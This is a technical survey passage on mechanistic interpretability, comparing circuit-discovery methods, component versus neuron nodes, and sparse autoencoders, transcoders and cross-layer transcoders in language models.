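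Li and Subramani also suggest that MLP blocks do general work that every task needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Of the other three, all attention heads, one sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute nothing on a given prompt. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt and concentrated on whatever the task depended on, with 47% on the names in IOI and 34% on the digits in Addition. The researchers examined only 16 prompts per task, and attention alone doesn't show what a head does with the information.

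They also looked for task-specific effects in the components that a pair of circuits did not share. Ablating these components generally harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained them. Addition was the exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on Addition but 25% on the other tasks.

The dominance of MLP blocks helps explain the earlier finding that EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56) than EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task (0.23). EAP-IG keeps selecting the same blocks whatever the task, while RelP usually selects more heads in the Gemma models and more components from later layers in general. RelP circuits for different tasks also overlapped more (about 0.38) than the two methods' circuits for the same task. Some of the apparent reuse of components across tasks therefore comes from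 the scoring method, not the model.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) give another example of such a preference in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used their software library, CircuitKIT, to run six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. One method, CD-T, tracks how much each component contributes as the activations move forward through the model. It found a circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness. Twelve of its 15 highest-scoring nodes were MLP blocks, and none of the other three was among the 15 attention heads that the researchers took as the known IOI circuit.

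### The effect of keeping the top 10%

Two random selections of a tenth of the nodes have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.05, whether there are 234 nodes or 239,616, so keeping the same percentage does not by itself make component circuits overlap more than neuron circuits. But a tenth of the components can be a far larger part of the model than a tenth of the neurons.

In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG component circuit for Addition consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, which contain 92% of the model's neurons. The average neuron circuit in the same model has 2,242 neurons, or about 1%. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks will probably make the model fail at every task, which would almost guarantee a specificity gap near zero. The control for necessity has to come from outside the circuit, where only two MLP blocks are left. In Llama-3.2-3B, the Addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, so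 the control cannot use the same type of component.

The Llama and Qwen models have more components, and their circuits could include dozens of heads. Pairs of task circuits overlapped less in these models, sharing 45% to 49% of their components, but the specificity gaps were still only −0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points. The circuits also included most of the MLP blocks (on average 17 to 28 of 28 in the Llama models and about 30 to 35 of 36 in Qwen3), so general damage to the model could explain these small gaps too.

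RelP's component circuits don't settle the question, because ablating the components RelP chose hurt only slightly more than ablating randomly chosen ones. The average gap was 5.4 points, and almost all of it came from the two Gemma models, where the gaps were 13.1 and 13.7. Arora and colleagues did find that RelP worked well on components for a different task, scoring edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1.

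The specificity gap changes with the percentage kept, as this explanation predicts. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of 10%, the average gap fell to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. When they kept only 1% of components, which is three nodes in the Gemma models, the Addition circuit became specific in most models. Part of the contrast in specificity therefore comes from how much of the model each ablation removes. A fairer test would ablate equal shares of the model at both node sizes.

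The contrast in reuse is harder to attribute to the threshold, because neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse at every percentage that Li and Subramani tried. A prompt's top 10% of neurons, some 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B, may be mostly unimportant ones whose ranking varies by chance, and stricter selection does help a little. With the top 10%, 851 neurons recurred on at least half of the Addition prompts, so reuse could be at most 4%. With the top 1%, 348 out of about 2,400 recurred, which allows up to 15%. For the harder ARC questions, the ceiling was still only 2%.

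*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, offers a common scale for circuits with different node sizes. It treats including a node as including all the edges that leave it, and including one coordinate of the node's output as including a small fraction of each edge:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of coordinates in the output of component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates in the circuit. A component with 2,000 output coordinates and 10 outgoing edges adds 10 to the circuit's size if all its coordinates are included, and 0.005 if only one is. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, rather than at a single cutoff. It then computes the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so lower scores are better.

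Circuits built from whole nodes do badly on this scale. For IOI in GPT-2 small, scoring nodes with integrated gradients gave 0.27, while scoring edges with a version of the same method gave 0.03. *MIB* attributes the difference to the many edges that come with each node, which prevent the circuit from being sparse. A common scale makes circuit sizes comparable, but because it counts edges, it also favours searches that can select edges individually.

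### Reuse as a property of the model

Li and Subramani acknowledge that overlap between circuits isn't necessarily a fault. A model may learn a few general operations and reuse them across many tasks, which could help it generalise. Their own results don't show whether the overlap comes from such reuse or from a coarse choice of nodes, but an earlier study of attention heads gives some evidence for reuse.

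Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, a task that lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either, or 78%. Only heads could be nodes, so MLP blocks did not inflate this figure. But Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years ("from 1741 to 17…") shares essentially no heads with its IOI circuit.

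They then used the IOI circuit to predict how to improve the model's performance on the other task. GPT-2 Medium was right on only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. In IOI, three heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a fourth directly lowers the score of the word it attends to. In Colored Objects, these heads helped little. When the researchers forced all four to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes.

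The higher accuracy is limited evidence, because choosing where the heads attend required knowing which colours were wrong. More convincing evidence comes from later in the circuit, where the heads that copy the answer attended less to the wrong colours after the change, as expected from the IOI circuit.

Li and Subramani object that studies of overlap, including this one, do not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the 78% alone, but the intervention provides stronger evidence because it tested a particular interaction between particular heads. Reuse is informative when a small circuit could have used different nodes and the shared nodes do the same job in both tasks. Overlap between two circuits that each contain almost every MLP block meets neither condition.

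### Component and neuron circuits in CircuitKIT

Seth and colleagues compared the faithfulness of component and neuron circuits for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. Unlike Li and Subramani's, their neuron circuits could contain parts of attention heads, because the nodes included the heads' output channels as well as MLP neurons. For the MLP neurons, Seth and colleagues used hidden values instead of CircuitKIT's default, which is coordinates of the block's output.

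The EAP-IG circuits, whether made of whole components or single neurons, reproduced the model's full performance when everything outside them took its values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers set everything outside to zero instead, the component circuit scored 0.35 and the neuron circuit 0.24. Plain EAP was less reliable for neurons. In the zero test, its component circuit scored 0.22, but its neuron circuit scored −0.35, which means the neuron circuit favoured the wrong name on its own.

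Both kinds of circuit kept 70% of the units (371 of 528 components and 825,754 of 1,179,648 neurons). The experiment therefore shows that the model can lose the lowest-ranked 30% of either components or neurons, but it gives little evidence about whether a small circuit would work. It also used only one model, one task and one random seed. Still, it suggests that an error in the scoring method can matter more as the nodes get smaller.

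### The same component at different token positions

A head or MLP block runs at every token in the prompt. Like most automatic searches, Li and Subramani's adds up each component's scores over all positions, so their component circuits don't show whether two tasks use a component at corresponding points in the prompt or at quite different ones.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that adding an edge's scores across token positions can cause. First, an edge that scores +100 at one token and −95 at another gets a total of 5 and looks unimportant. Second, an edge with a small effect at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. To measure the first error, they ranked edges for IOI in GPT-2 small twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once not. The top 1% of edges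 differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. When they kept the method fixed and changed only the subset of data, the top edges differed by only 3.9%. The test for the second error gave similar figures, 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their alternative treats each component at each position as a separate node. It also scores the connections through which a head reads from earlier tokens, since those are the only edges between positions. On the task of completing a range of years, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Much of this reduction comes from being able to include an edge at one position without including it at every position.

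Separate positions are easy to compare across prompts only when every prompt has the same layout. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They call this division a schema, and it plays much the same role as a brain atlas. The result depends on where the spans begin and end. In the task with years, one schema put all four digits of the starting year in a single span, and another split them into the first two and the last two. Circuits found with the single span were less faithful than those found with the split at small sizes, but more faithful at larger sizes.

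## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Researchers who use learned features as nodes must also choose between sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). This choice affects which edges they can draw and how long the paths through the graph are.

### From SAE to transcoder to CLT

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$, they compute

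$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction it responds to, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features can be completely off. Training minimises

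$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active on each token and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns can lower the penalty without making fewer features active, so researchers often fix the columns' length. Some SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

To get a transcoder, let $x$ be the input to an MLP block and replace the target $x$ with the block's output $y$:

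$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

An SAE can also be trained to output $y$, but its input is then also $y$. The transcoder must compute $y$ from $x$, as the block does.

A CLT has an encoder at every layer, and each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. The prediction for the MLP block in layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of all layers up to $\ell$ write there:

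$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained all layers together on the summed errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\ell} \|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\left(c\,\|w_i^{\ell}\|\, z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $w_i^{\ell}$ is the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end, and $c$ is a constant. The extra decoders make CLTs large. A 16-layer model needs 136 decoder matrices instead of 16. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

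### What an edge measures

Suppose an MLP neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two SAE features before the block. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the neuron is off, and a small change in $a$ doesn't affect its output. If $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the neuron outputs 0.5, and a small increase in $a$ raises the output by the same amount. The gradient along the edge from $a$ through this neuron is therefore 0 on one prompt and 1 on another, although $a$ is the same on both. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature in a real model is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. An edge between two SAE features on either side of an MLP block depends on all of these neurons and holds only near the input on which the researcher measured it.

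A transcoder moves the non-linearity from the edge into the node. If a transcoder feature took the place of the neuron, $a$ would contribute 1 to the feature's input on both prompts, and the graph would record separately whether the feature was active. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \cdot w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt. In the simplest case, both features are at the same token position and $s$ reaches $t$ through the residual stream alone. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is then the dot product of the decoder vector of $s$ and the encoder vector of $t$, which is the same on every prompt. If the weight is 0.5, an activation of 3 gives an edge of 1.5. The edges into a feature, together with constant terms, add up exactly to its input before the ReLU.

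This sum is exact only if the researcher freezes two other non-linear parts of the model at their values on the prompt: normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block uses it, and the attention pattern, which determines how much each head draws on each earlier token. When the path from $s$ to $t$ goes through an attention head, the weight depends on how strongly the head attended, so it varies between prompts.

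With attention frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended where it did. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but leaves out the important step, in which an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". An SAE circuit can include more of the model, because researchers can train SAEs on the residual stream and the outputs of attention heads.

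The fixed weights alone are not a circuit, because when millions of features share one residual stream, some pairs have large weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in their data.

### How a CLT shortens paths

Suppose a three-layer model carries the concept of Copenhagen to its output. The first MLP block detects the name and adds 1 unit in the Copenhagen direction of the residual stream. The second block reads that unit and adds 1 more. The third reads the 2 units now in the stream and adds another 2, so the output receives 4.

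With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph has three Copenhagen features. The layer-1 feature affects the output directly, through layer 2, through layer 3, and through both. Each route carries 1 of the 4 units, and the longest has three edges. A CLT can replace all three features with one in layer 1, whose decoders write 1, 1 and 2 units to the three layers. The predicted MLP outputs are identical, but the graph now has a single edge of strength 4 from the feature to the output.

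Such chains are common in real models. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, and normalisation shrinks everything in it, so a model has to keep amplifying information that later layers need. Ameisen and colleagues traced how an 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features, and the CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt's tokens to the output had 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

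Shorter paths are easier to read and reduce the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But the CLT graph left out steps that appeared in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. If the model really works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents the mechanism.

### Replacement models and error nodes

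A replacement model is the original model with its MLP blocks swapped for transcoders. In the full version, each layer's features read the output of the altered earlier layers, so errors build up with depth. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With all the MLP blocks replaced, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features did worse.

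This test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but the study used its own task prompts and a different kind of transcoder.

Attribution graphs describe a local replacement model built for one prompt. The researcher freezes attention and normalisation, then adds back whatever the transcoders failed to predict at each layer and position, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because a dictionary with no features would also match once its errors were added back.

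The added corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them. In an extreme case described by Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in garbled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

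When researchers test a circuit on its own, they have to run it without these corrections. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) kept the 200 most important CLT features on each Mary-and-John prompt, counting a feature at two token positions twice. Average faithfulness was 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B, where it varied greatly between prompts.

### Replacement and completeness scores

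Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of paths from the prompt's tokens to the output that run entirely through features, with each path weighted by its strength. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming edges that come from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

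To calculate the strength of a path, researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights, rescale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1, and multiply along the path. Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature receives half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Completeness is higher because it counts each step separately instead of multiplying them.

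Ameisen and colleagues compare the two kinds of transcoder on a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone":

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length could account for most of the difference in replacement scores. If 80% of the influence at every step came from features or tokens, a path of 2.3 edges would avoid error nodes about 60% of the time. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 edges would avoid them about 40% of the time. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt, but it suggests that a CLT can get a much higher replacement score with features that are only slightly more accurate. Skipping a step raises a CLT's score even if the model itself performs that step.

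Ameisen and colleagues also tested the model's own neurons, setting weakly active ones to zero. These neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores, and CLTs did best. With equal training compute, the advantage of CLTs over per-layer transcoders was smaller, and the two were comparable on some measures. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two as substitutes for MLP blocks in an image-recognition model and found that they behaved very similarly.

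Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are well above the figures in the table, but they used other models and prompts. They also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Do transcoders give worse features than SAEs?

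Evidence from 2024 was mixed on whether transcoders, which give cleaner edges than SAEs, have worse features. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, and reported that transcoders did worse than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the choice of target was not the only possible reason for the disagreement.

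In 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose recommended switching to transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) summarises their results: transcoder features had higher interpretability scores on average, though transcoders sometimes reconstructed the block's output less accurately. Adding a skip connection fixed this. It is a matrix that maps the block's input straight to its output:

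$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The skip connection handles the linear part of the block's computation, and the features handle the rest. In a circuit, the skip connection also lets an earlier feature influence a later one through the block without acting through any of the block's features.

A fairer comparison changes only the target or the input. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with the same architecture and settings on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. The SAE reconstructed an MLP block's output from that output, while the transcoder predicted the same output from the block's input. At the same sparsity, transcoders were as accurate as SAEs or slightly more accurate in all six cases (three layers, each with separate blocks for text and image).

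An accurate SAE or transcoder may not have learned the units the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer* with a small language model whose units they knew. They trained it on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. Each block's output was therefore a sum of 8 vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, which is the structure an SAE assumes. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder of the same size and sparsity on one block, and found the learned feature closest to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

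The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with other rules for choosing active features, but the test favours it because the block has the same basic form as a transcoder. An ordinary MLP block has far fewer neurons, with most concepts presumably in superposition, so no transcoder could copy it so directly. Although the transcoder missed only about 1% of the variance in the block's output, its average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Poor matches for rare neurons may partly explain this large angle, since the average counts rare and common neurons equally.

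These studies mostly compare dictionaries one block at a time, which reveals little about whether whole circuits would differ. Mazur and colleagues tested whether a transcoder's edges are useful. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one, so they suppressed a feature for red along with three others, and varied how they chose those three. Suppressing features from the attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Suppressing features that were often active together with the red one, which researchers could also find with an SAE, gave it in 76.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But suppressing the graph's features ruined the object in fewer images (13.8% versus 21.7%).

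### The right output by a different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and a different set of features is another way to describe it. A transcoder is also a hypothesis about how the model computes something, and many algorithms can give the same answers. A transcoder that learned a different algorithm from the model's could predict the model well on familiar text and fail on unusual inputs.

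Olah built a small example in which a transcoder imitates a block that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned the correct features, one for the positive values and one for the negative values of each input. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest zero. The transcoder learned an extra feature specific to that point, although the block treats the point like any other. The correct solution uses three active features on the repeated point, while the memorised solution uses only one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorisation.

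Olah calls the results very preliminary. He also partly answers his own objection by pointing out that a per-layer transcoder has to match the model's true state after every block, using a single non-linear step each time, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. CLTs are less constrained, because a feature in layer 1 can supply layer 3's output without any feature in between. In the three-layer Copenhagen example, the CLT matches the model on every ordinary run but responds differently to interventions. Removing the second MLP block from the model lowers the output from 4 to 2, since the third block then has only 1 unit to double. Removing the CLT feature's contribution to layer 2 lowers the output only to 3.

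*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows a trained CLT taking such a shortcut. According to a LessWrong post about the work, the researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. The first layer computes whether inputs $a$ and $b$ differ and whether $c$ and $d$ differ, and the second computes whether both pairs differ. Per-layer transcoders reproduced the two steps. The CLT predicted both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features, because its first-layer features worked as a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs. But the real network fails if its second layer doesn't receive the first layer's outputs.

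The sparsity penalty favors one feature that writes to many layers over a chain of features. Because tanh never exceeds 1, an active feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, however many layers it writes to, while a chain of three features can add up to $3\lambda$. Even without this limit, writing equally to $N$ layers makes a feature's joined decoder vector only $\sqrt{N}$ times as long, whereas $N$ separate features add $N$ times the penalty of one.

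The evidence from language models is less conclusive. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder in the same way on GPT-2 small. Only the CLT had far more active features in the first layer than in later ones, often over three times as many. A CLT that takes shortcuts would show this pattern, but so would one that works as intended, because a CLT is meant to represent a recurring concept once, in the layer where it first appears.

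The researchers also compared graphs for the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised, at the point where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, where the output depended mostly on features in the first two layers, as if the model had simply memorised the text. The intervention is good evidence that the CLT graph leaves out something the model uses. It doesn't show that the CLT's design caused the omission, and the researchers accept that the per-layer graph could be the misleading one.

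One reader of the post wrote that the licence case might just mean that this particular CLT had missed a feature. Another cared about faithfulness only where a lack of it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than the 16 it was trained on.

Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a CLT might use different mechanisms from the model. To test for this, they ablated features in 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Part of this agreement comes from the test's design. With attention frozen, an intervention is almost guaranteed to confirm a direct edge, so only the effects further along a path are a real test.

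A broader test compared the effects of making the same change to the model and to its local replacement. With CLTs, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their errors were smaller after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries they built up slightly faster after several. On this test, CLTs are not clearly less faithful than per-layer transcoders, and neither reliably predicts an intervention's effects many layers later.

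Changes to training may help. Olah added a term that makes the transcoder respond to small changes in its input as the real block does, which largely removed the memorised feature in his example. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tested transcoders that help a base model imitate a reasoning model. The test replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with the imitations. Without an extra training term called a bridging loss, the internal activations still matched closely, but the mixed models' predictions were much further from the reasoning model's. For CLTs, the researchers who built the two-layer network suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers. One reader who had tried a separate penalty on CLTs for Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

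## Whether learned features improve on neurons

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, and the graphs built from it contain error nodes. A graph of neurons avoids both problems, since neurons are the model's own hidden values. Researchers mostly turned to dictionaries anyway, because they believed neuron circuits would be too large to read. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons, a circuit has to include many of them, and most will also respond to things unrelated to the task.

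Arora and colleagues traced much of this belief to two choices in earlier comparisons. Researchers had counted the coordinates of an MLP block's output as its neurons and scored those neurons with integrated gradients. Changing both choices made neuron circuits about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features.

### Hidden activations instead of MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each corrupted prompt switched the subject between singular and plural, and the metric was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each of four sentence templates, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then replaced everything else with its average activation and measured faithfulness and completeness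 on 40 new pairs.

With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though each layer has 14,336 hidden activations and only 4,096 output coordinates. Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results.

Arora and colleagues explain this by arguing that hidden activations are a privileged basis. The architecture treats the individual coordinates specially, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with them. In an MLP block, the non-linear function acts on each hidden value separately, so the choice of coordinates affects what the block computes. For example, ReLU turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

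No such function acts on the coordinates of the block's output, which go straight into the residual stream. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices that write to it and read from it would give a model with the same predictions but different output coordinates. There is therefore little reason to expect a single output coordinate to mean anything.

This would also explain the difference in size. A hidden neuron that detects plural subjects adds one vector to the residual stream, usually with non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. A circuit of hidden activations can include the neuron as one node, while a circuit of outputs may need thousands of coordinates to reproduce its effect. Each of those coordinates also carries contributions from the other neurons in the block.

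The explanation is a hypothesis, but the scores are consistent with it. Hidden activations had more extreme scores than outputs did, so a few top nodes accounted for more of the total effect. The top hidden neurons came from many layers, while the top outputs came mostly from the last two layers.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

With integrated gradients, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than circuits of hidden neurons. RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also slightly helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs but did not help SAEs trained on the residual stream.

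Integrated gradients is the averaging method behind EAP-IG. It took ten backward passes in this experiment, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs one backward pass, because it freezes attention patterns, normalisation and part of the MLP's non-linearity at their values on the prompt. It also corrects an error that comes from the design of recent MLP blocks. Llama's blocks are gated, which means that each hidden value is a product of two projections of the input $x$:

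$$h = s\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

Here $s$ is the part that RelP freezes. Doubling $x$ quadruples $h$, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives $2h$ instead of $h$. This would inflate the score of a path through ten such blocks about a thousandfold. RelP halves the gradient at each product, so the inputs' scores add up to $h$.

The scoring method probably matters more for neurons than for learned features, because a dictionary already narrows the candidates. When Li and Subramani searched for feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B, only 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 SAE features had a non-zero score on any one prompt. The rest had the same activation, usually zero, on the clean and corrupted versions of the prompt. The model's 239,616 neurons are hardly ever exactly zero, so the scoring method has to choose from nearly all of them. With whole components as nodes,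 the scoring method made little difference. On the *MIB* benchmark's tasks for Llama 3.1, RelP and plain EAP both averaged 0.08, and EAP-IG averaged 0.10 (lower is better).

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, varied the scoring method while keeping neurons as the unit. For each prompt, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together and tested the groups by ablation. They counted a group as explaining a layer's contribution to a prediction if removing the group changed the prediction a lot and the group could substitute for nearly all the MLP neurons in that layer.

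Neuron groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 9.94% of test prompts when neurons were scored by activation times gradient, 6.31% when scored by gradient alone, and 2.72% when scored by activation alone. Groups with randomly shuffled members reached 2.91%, so a researcher who ranked neurons by activation alone would have concluded that neuron groups explain no more than random groups do.

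Arora and colleagues similarly criticize *Circuit Tracing* for testing neurons selected by how active they were, without trying gradient-based tracing on them.

### How far small neuron circuits extend

Grammar seems to be a favourable case for neurons. In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts to find groups of up to 128 neurons and another ten million to test them. The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the test prompts, and at least 12 layers' contributions on 3.3%. Only 2.9% of the groups they classified had to do with grammar, but these covered 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explained.

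One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these six greatly changed the model's predictions (median KL divergence 4.99). Removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers instead gave a median of only 0.053. The researchers kept just four of those others, which are important on a large share of all prompts.

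The other 90% of prompts may still have small neuron circuits that the search missed, because it looked only at the last token of each prompt and allowed each neuron to belong to just one group at a time. But a model clearly uses far more than 200 neurons to process ordinary text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and allowing the models' loss to rise by 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons. The largest needed 21.5%, a smaller share but about twenty times as many neurons. A circuit for agreement can be much smaller because it only has to preserve the difference between two verb forms.

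A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. One neuron in the agreement circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes its role fairly clear. But one of the strongest neurons is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, although they found interpretable groups of neurons in a circuit for state capitals. Edges are a bigger problem, since starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

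Several researchers argued in late 2026 that neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call them sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

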